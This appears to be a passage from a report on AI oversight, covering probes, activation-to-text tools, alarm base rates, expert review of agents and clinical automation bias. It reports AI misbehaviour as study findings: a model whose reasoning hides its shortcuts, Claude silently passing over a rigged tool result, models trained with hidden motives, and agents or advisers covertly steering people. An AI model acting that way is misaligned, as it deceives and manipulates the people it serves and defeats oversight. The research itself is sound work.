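If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned would rise from 11 to 46. A manager who tracked the problem by what the model wrote would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

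A person who relies on a reasoning monitor needs to know whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning. She can't tell from the text, because reasoning that never mentions a shortcut looks the same whether or not the model took one.

### Probes for invented statements

A probe reads a model's activations, so it can work even when the model's reasoning leaves something out. Miao and Ungar's probe tracked a small model's accuracy with a correlation of 0.80, although the model's stated confidence was a poor guide. Other probes estimate whether a statement is true, and a developer could use one to warn a doctor that a sentence about a drug is probably invented.

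Most such probes sort statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that an invented statement may be neither, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", where both the drug and the disease are fictitious. A model has no information for or against this statement, but a two-category probe must still label it true or false, and may do so with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore fit three probes, for true, false and neither, and combine the results into a probability for each. Conformal prediction then turns these probabilities into a set of labels. A set containing only "neither" could reasonably trigger a fabrication warning.

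They tested this approach and several common probes on 16 open models, using statements about cities, word meanings and the uses of drugs. The common probes did not give a signal that carried over reliably from one setting to another. In some settings they did worse than asking the model whether the statement was true.

The labels that researchers use to fit a probe are part of the difficulty. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, nothing in the model's activations marks the statement as false. The probe may then reflect human knowledge instead of the information in the model. A middling score, such as 0.5, could also mean either that the model has little information about the statement or that the probe can't read its activations well. A doctor would have reason to doubt the statement in the first case and to ignore the probe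 in the second.

A hospital can partly resolve this by testing the probe on statements it knows to be true or false, drawn from the field where it will use the system. The doctor will still get a score without a reason. The method by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad examines every token in a statement, so a display could mark the words that triggered the warning, and the doctor would not have to check the whole answer.

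### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that produces a written description of a model's activations. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is

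variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A tool that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The copies first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which typically brings them to 0.3 or 0.4. By the end of training, the tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's researchers used the interpretability tool before they released Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, they asked the model for a calculation whose answer was 491 and had it use software that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so someone who read only the response would have assumed that the software had returned 491. The interpretability tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure, and a separate technique for tracing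 influences inside the network supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which researchers trained a small Claude model to have one hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. None of the auditors had access to the training data that created the motive. Those with the tool usually failed to identify it, but they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

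The tool generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to produce a description for every token of a long transcript. The tool is better suited to investigating a case that something else has flagged.

### Are the descriptions faithful?

A good reconstruction does not prove that a description is accurate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Similarly, a nurse sent to fetch "the patient in the red scarf" can find the right person even if the scarf is orange, and the description gives no idea of what is wrong with the patient. Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in written reasoning, where people mistake text that accompanies a process for a report on that process.

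*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging faithfulness claim by claim instead of giving a whole description one score. Anyone can check claims about the text the model was processing against the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so and found that a substantial share were false, and that this share did not fall as training went on. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

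Claims about the model's own processing have no text to compare with, and these are the ones a monitor is for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them indirectly:

- They edited a description and used the difference to alter the model's activations. When a description indicated that a poem's next line would end in "rabbit", they changed the references to suit "mouse". The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts, so the description had captured something that affected the output.
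- They deleted claims one at a time. Losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to judge any single claim.
- They compared situations in which the model should and should not register that it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing on 26% of problems from a public coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

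The last comparison has a weakness, because benchmark problems are often recognisable from their wording and a tool that merely summarised the prompt might produce a similar difference. The researchers partly addressed this by steering the activations connected with awareness of testing, which changed the descriptions as they had predicted. They also acknowledge that a language model with the full prompt would probably do well on their main accuracy tests without reading any activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the related concern that such descriptions may reflect something other than what the monitored model knows.

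Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to make the process easier to check. Their tool reconstructs the passage that the activations came from, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction and see whether an answer follows from it. The tool recovered the gist of a passage up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method, and its details up to 9.3 points more often.

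According to Lindsey, such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

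For a doctor or a manager, a paragraph about a model's activations is a lead to follow up. In the case of the rigged calculation, the researchers could compare the paragraph with the results of a second technique and with the original transcript, but few users have either.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if bad outputs are rare. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs and 1% of them are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the 1,000 bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 good ones:

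- True alarms: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False alarms: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950
- Chance that an alarm is true: 900 ÷ 5,850 = 15%

In general, if b is the share of outputs that are bad, c the share of bad outputs caught and f the share of good outputs wrongly flagged,

Pr(bad | alarm) = cb ÷ (cb + f(1 − b))

The answer depends heavily on b, which is a property of the system and its cases, not of the monitor. The table varies only b, for the same monitor.

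| Share of outputs that are bad | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

A developer who tests a monitor on a set in which half the outputs are bad will see a much better result than a hospital will, because a smaller share of the hospital's outputs are bad. For the same reason, a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false as the AI system improves, even though the monitor is as good as ever.

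Whether 15% is high enough depends on how long an alarm takes to investigate. If each one takes five minutes, the hospital spends 6.5 × 5 minutes, or about half an hour, for every bad output it finds. That is worthwhile if the output could have led to a missed cancer, but too long if it only misspelt a name. The rule for biopsies applies here too, with investigation time in place of the needless biopsy.

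Lowering the false-alarm rate increases the chance that an alarm is true more than raising the catch rate does. If the monitor caught every bad output, the share of alarms that are true would rise only from 15% to 17%. To raise that share to 50%, the hospital would have to cut false alarms from 5% of good outputs to 0.9%. A second monitor could check the flagged outputs. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, 810 true alarms and about 248 false ones would remain, so 77% of alarms would be true, but 90 more bad outputs would be missed. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

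Monitors that examine a transcript at many points also accumulate false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues marked a transcript as showing awareness of testing if any of 50 descriptions did. If each description had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would raise a false alarm.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor used at Anthropic. After each response, a short instruction has Claude assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 7% of the alarms would be true.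 These figures do not count misuse that both the monitor and the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report, however, that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### What an alert should contain

When 15% of alarms are true, a doctor who accepts every alert will usually be wrong, and one who ignores them all will miss 900 bad outputs in 1,000. She has to sort them, and for that she needs evidence she can check. "Possible error" gives her nothing to work with. Suppose instead that the system reported that a lump had grown by four millimetres since last year's scan, and she received this alert:

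> The report compares this scan with one from March 2025, but the patient's record contains no scan from that date. Of the last 200 alerts of this kind, 31 were correct. Check the date in the record before using the comparison.

The first two sentences give the evidence. They refer to the patient's record, which the reader can check in less than a minute to settle the question without relying on the monitor. When the evidence is a passage of reasoning, the alert should quote it, because the monitor could introduce mistakes by summarizing it. When the evidence is a description of activations, the alert should give the theme that recurs across several descriptions and omit details that appear only once.

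The third sentence gives the monitor's error rate. The doctor needs to know what share of alerts of this kind have proved correct in her own hospital, and how many cases that share is based on, since 31 out of 200 is much firmer evidence than 3 out of 20. A maker might instead advertise that its monitor "catches 90% of errors", which a reader could easily take to mean that an alert is 90% likely to be right.

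The last sentence gives her an instruction. The hospital can choose it in advance by weighing the burden of an investigation against the harm from an uncaught error, so she doesn't have to do this at each alert. The right instruction will be to stop and call a colleague for some alerts, and to carry on and leave a note for others.

The assessments that Zhang and colleagues describe contain some of these elements. Each gives the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The priority lets reviewers start with the most serious cases, which matters when most alarms are false. Reviewers would know how sceptical to be if each assessment also showed how often reviewers had confirmed past alarms of the same priority.

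Users also need to know how likely an output is to be bad when no alarm appears. In the example of 100,000 outputs, 100 of the 94,150 outputs without an alarm are bad, or about 0.1%, compared with 1% overall. If the monitor caught only 16% of bad outputs, about 0.9% of the outputs without an alarm would be bad, so the absence of an alarm would mean almost nothing. Trusting this weaker monitor could even do harm. Suppose doctors who check every output with moderate care would find 30% of the errors. If they come to check only what the monitor flags, they will find at most 16%. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors check a random sample of unflagged outputs, which would also show how many errors the monitor misses. False alarms can also lead people to ignore true ones, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue.

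### Tests with human readers

The main tests of these monitors used AI readers. Duzan and Cooper Stickland used a version of GPT-5 as the reader, and Anthropic used AI agents as the auditors that looked for the hidden motive. Two Anthropic researchers read 186 descriptions of activations and agreed with an automatic grader on 97% of them, but they were judging whether a description mentioned testing, not deciding what to do about it.

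The experiment by Palod and colleagues is closer to what a user does. Full written reasoning seemed to help participants judge answers to exam problems, but they read the reasoning themselves, with no monitor to direct them to the suspicious part.

Researchers could test this directly by giving people outputs that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, along with a monitor that misses some errors and raises false alarms at a realistic rate. Some participants would see only the alarm, others would also see the evidence for it, and others would see the evidence and the monitor's error rate. Researchers could then measure how often people reject wrong outputs and keep right ones, separately for outputs with and without an alarm. The results for outputs without an alarm would show whether the monitor had made people less careful. The evidence might persuade people without helping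 them judge the output, as many explanations of answers do. Judging would be even harder if the monitored system were an agent that had taken hundreds of steps before anyone looked.

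## Can people judge the work of an AI agent?

An AI agent carries out a whole task in many steps, using tools such as files, programs and websites. Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether the hospital's scan-reading system has reduced missed cancers. The agent has to decide which patients to include, how soon after a scan a cancer must be found to count as missed, and what to compare the results with. It then writes and runs the analysis code and returns a report. The doctor who must act on the report sees one result that depends on dozens of choices, few of which she made.

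Attaching a confidence figure to such a report is hard. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Many steps also have no right answer, so the agent cannot report a probability that it got them right. For example, it could reasonably count cancers found within one year of a scan or within two, and no biopsy would show which it should have chosen.

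### Checking work that has a right answer

Software is a comparatively easy case because code either meets its requirements or does not. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, drew up plans with the agent and reviewed its finished work, but they rarely watched it while it ran, perhaps because they mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and agents now take on much longer tasks.

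The developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. If they asked the agent to fix one problem, they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. So they took shortcuts. They skimmed the code, approved the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Some gave two agents the same prompt and felt reassured when the results agreed, though two models often make the same mistakes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning an agent displayed because there was too much of it.

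*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such checks succeed. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and had an error that the automatic checks missed in two. Participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 missed errors for which the researchers had a result. The table shows the main route to a fix.

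| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two errors in other ways. When an attempt failed, it was usually because the person checked the wrong thing. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

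People who missed an error were usually confident that the code met all the requirements, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After three tasks, participants saw their results, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better checks in the second half but did not check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

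An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive.

Delegating more can also make work look more complete than it is. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Qianou Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but finished less of it. Anthropic's economic research on its coding agent, Claude Code, found that people who knew the subject of a task recovered from errors more easily,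 and that this knowledge mattered more than coding skill.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of supervising agents that click and type on a person's screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and what it was doing on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes the related difficulty of giving people a record of the agent's steps that is informative without being overwhelming.

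### A trial of decisions with no right answer

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what, used Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative.

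The cooperative subsidized an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to stop it, but had not said how to measure productivity. Participants therefore faced four analytical choices before they made a recommendation:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
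| Method | Compare changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare the two groups directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Those that joined | All members |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally | Give larger producers more weight |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | Stop it |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose, for example, that the service raises productivity by 5% on the 40% of member farms that joined but would raise it by only 2% on the rest. One analyst could correctly consider only the farms that joined and report 5%, well above the board's threshold. Another could just as correctly consider all members and report 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.2%, which is borderline.

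For each participant and each of the five choices, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

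On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points (p = 0.069), and could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 35 points. But the agent also influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. The four analytical options it happened to favour predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and such analyses tend to overstate the strength of patterns.

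Afterwards, participants correctly recalled most of what they had chosen, and just over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The rest may still have been aware of its influence, since someone justifying a statistical method will naturally give reasons for it and may not think to say where she heard them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

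Experts can fail to notice this kind of influence even without AI. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. KIberblick reports that for 77% of the choices in the cooperative trial, the AI agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. For 39% of the choices, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

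The trial probably overstates what an ordinary agent would do, because hidden instructions told this one to take a side and argue for it. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of professional analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so registration protects less against choosing an analysis to suit the results. The 72-point effect is too large for late registration to explain, but the delay is another reason to be cautious about the smaller effects.

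The agent also appeared to help. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI, and IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, states that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code. Among people who used the agent, the figure was 6%, and their median time was 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked without AI. Those percentages correspond to about 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but people who choose to work without AI may differ from those who don't, so the agent may not account for all of it.

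### Is it a fault to follow the agent?

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance depends on there being a right answer. In their trial, both options were defensible, so nobody could sort the participants' choices into overreliance and correct reliance.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option raised the odds that people preferred it by about five to eight times, yet at least three-quarters of their users called them helpful. Following those advisers was plainly harmful, unlike following the agent in the cooperative trial, which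 led to an analysis that a competent expert could have defended.

An analyst who has no preference between two sound methods can reasonably accept an agent's suggestion, as she might a colleague's. She loses nothing and saves time that she could spend looking for real errors. Switching is harder to defend for participants who had already taken a side. They may have switched because they heard a good argument, but a coin flip had decided which option the agent would argue for, and an equally good argument was available for their original choice. The agent's choice of side was therefore no evidence that the option was better.

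The people who use the analysis face the more serious problem. The cooperative's board would have taken an analyst's signature to mean that an expert had considered how to measure productivity and chosen a method for her own reasons. Whoever made the choice, the board needs to know if another defensible method would have reversed the recommendation. If none would have, it hardly matters how the method was chosen.

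### When everyone uses the same model

In the trial, coin flips set the agents' preferences, so they varied between participants, but ordinary users of a model would all get agents with much the same preferences. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choice would have produced any particular combination of five in about 3% of runs.

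As a result, separate teams could reach the same conclusion without doing so independently. Suppose ten teams each choose between two defensible methods. If each team is equally likely to choose either, at least eight will agree about 11% of the time. If they all use a model that prefers the same method, and each team has an 86% chance of following that preference, at least eight will agree about 85% of the time. A reader who counted their agreement as ten separate judgments would overstate the evidence, because the teams share the model's preference. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that such false consensus could also make reviews of AI safety less independent.

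A second reviewer who uses the same model might not help. She may find errors in the code, but she will probably make the same choices as the first analyst, and she won't flag those choices when looking for errors because they are not errors.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's point about process plants, arguing that using agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. A person who approves an agent's actions has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee the consequences, but the agent produces material faster than she can read it. After many requests for approval, she stops paying close attention. She also gets less practice at the work itself, so she becomes less able to recognise a mistake.

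They add that training could make this worse. Suppose a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success. A tired user approves a smooth summary that she would have questioned when alert, and training then makes such summaries more common. This can happen whenever approval doesn't match correctness, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks her to authorise them. They also argue that better explanations and logs will not solve the problem, because these help only people who still have the skill and attention to use them. If the people giving feedback have stopped checking, training on their preferences cannot be relied on to produce the better-aligned agents that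 some expect will need less oversight.

The evidence for fading attention is stronger than the evidence for fading skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on research into older kinds of automation, and they call the feedback through training a potential risk. They did not track people over months to see whether they got worse at overseeing agents. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved within a session, after they saw their results. That suggests regular feedback could offset some of the decline, if an organisation can find out which of its overseers' decisions were wrong.

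Planting known errors in an agent's work can show whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues propose this among many other measures, including regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and grouping related actions so that a person reviews them together. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results.

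Overseers need some things that software does not provide. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. A Social Science Research Council summary of fieldwork in a biology laboratory adds that overseers must be able to act before a small mistake spreads. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors who reviewed AI conversations over three months found that a filter helped them focus their effort, but even with the new interface they remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference.

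### Remedies and the evidence for them

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. Their trial tested neither proposal. The nearest evidence on two-sided arguments is the weak result on exam problems in Palod and colleagues' study. Researchers could test two-sided arguments directly by repeating the cooperative trial with an agent that has a preference but argues both sides, and measuring how far the 72-point effect falls.

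Asking for the person's view first has been tested more, but on single answers. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, answering first did not make people significantly more accurate. In the cooperative trial, participants who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which is also some reason to doubt that asking first helps. But they may not have written down their reasons, and doing so might make a view harder to abandon.

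If an agent stops for approval partway through a task, a person could catch an early error before it affects later steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier work in which users preferred approving steps along the way to a single check at the end, but this preference is not evidence that they catch more errors that way.

An agent could also flag the steps it is unsure about. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words in single answers, people rejected more bad advice but apparently also more good advice. Flagging could also miss important choices when several options are defensible. The agent that chose the same five options in 91% of runs would look almost certain of them by any measure based on repeated sampling, so it might flag none of the choices that decided the result.

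An agent could record its choices whether or not it is unsure about them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests standing instructions that make an agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on 17 interviews, reports that scientists who use agents need to know which methods an agent used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce its results. For agents that act on a screen, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests screenshots or short video replays, which would show what happened without relying on the agent's account.

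None of these works tests whether such a record improves decisions, and people may not read a long one. For a data analysis, the agent could shorten the record by repeating the calculation with every combination of choices. The cooperative's four choices, each with two options, give 2⁴ = 16 analyses. If 15 of them cleared the board's threshold, the analyst could recommend expansion without defending each choice. If the result depended on whether the analysis covered all members or only those that had joined, she could take that one question to the board. The agent would still have decided which choices to list, so she would have to check whether it had left any out.

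## What has happened in hospitals and weather offices?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were volunteers with little at stake. Doctors and weather forecasters use computer predictions in their daily work, and studies of them show how far the laboratory findings apply to professionals.

### How radiologists combine an AI's figures with their own

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest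 specialists as the correct answer.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average. The gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did not ignore the AI. Very low probabilities from the AI made the radiologists more accurate, mid-range ones made them less accurate, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

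Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how a radiologist revises her opinion:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × her own log odds

The odds are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled.

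Giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, but ignoring the overlap can send her the wrong way. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and she estimates one patient's chance of having it at 45% before the AI reports 30%. If she ignores the overlap, she takes 30% as further evidence of disease because it is well above 10%, and with the weights above she would raise her estimate to about 54%. But if the AI usually reports 60% for X-rays that look this suspicious to her, a figure of 30% is a reason to lower her estimate.

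Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by what this theory predicts and compared the results with and without the AI:

| Predicted effect of seeing the AI | Share of assessments | Observed change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Could help or harm | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Harms | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The pattern fits the theory, but the researchers inferred the double counting from the radiologists' answers and did not vary it directly. They calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its figures. If a missed finding is very harmful, radiologists would take about half the cases, mostly without the AI. The researchers consider one finding at a time and assume that radiologists would read X-rays the same way if they knew the AI had already handled the easy ones.

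### When the advice is wrong

In a 2023 trial published in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

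Healthcare Dive reports that an ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered only 2.3 of those, which could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians had this evidence on the screen but did not reject the model's advice often enough.

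Written reasoning seemed to work better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Those who saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The gains were smaller with a diagnosis without reasoning (5.0 points) and with a list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points), and both could be due to chance.

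But the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of the time) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%) or a list (65%, counting only the first item). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Advice could also make the least difference in those cases, so it is unclear from this study whether the reasoning itself helped.

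Lists of alternatives are supposed to stop doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. In this study, when the first item on the list was wrong, radiologists repeated that answer in 63% to 80% of cases. With the other two formats, they repeated the model's wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases. The model got partly different cases wrong in each format, which may explain some of the gap.

Experience only partly protects mammogram readers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced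 readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

### Doctors and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early randomized trial, compared doctors who had access to GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. Access made no significant difference to their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

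In later trials, researchers deliberately put errors in the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, some of its suggestions contained serious errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it and that the doctors who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

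A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a warning signal on 72 trained doctors. Three of the six recommendations they saw contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

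This is some of the best evidence that a case-by-case signal can help professionals. The trial tested the signal together with an overall accuracy figure, but the results of Behzad and colleagues suggest that the figure contributed little. The signal would probably help less in practice. Errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to spot than a model's natural errors, which other models often share. Also, half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, and with a lower error rate a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms.

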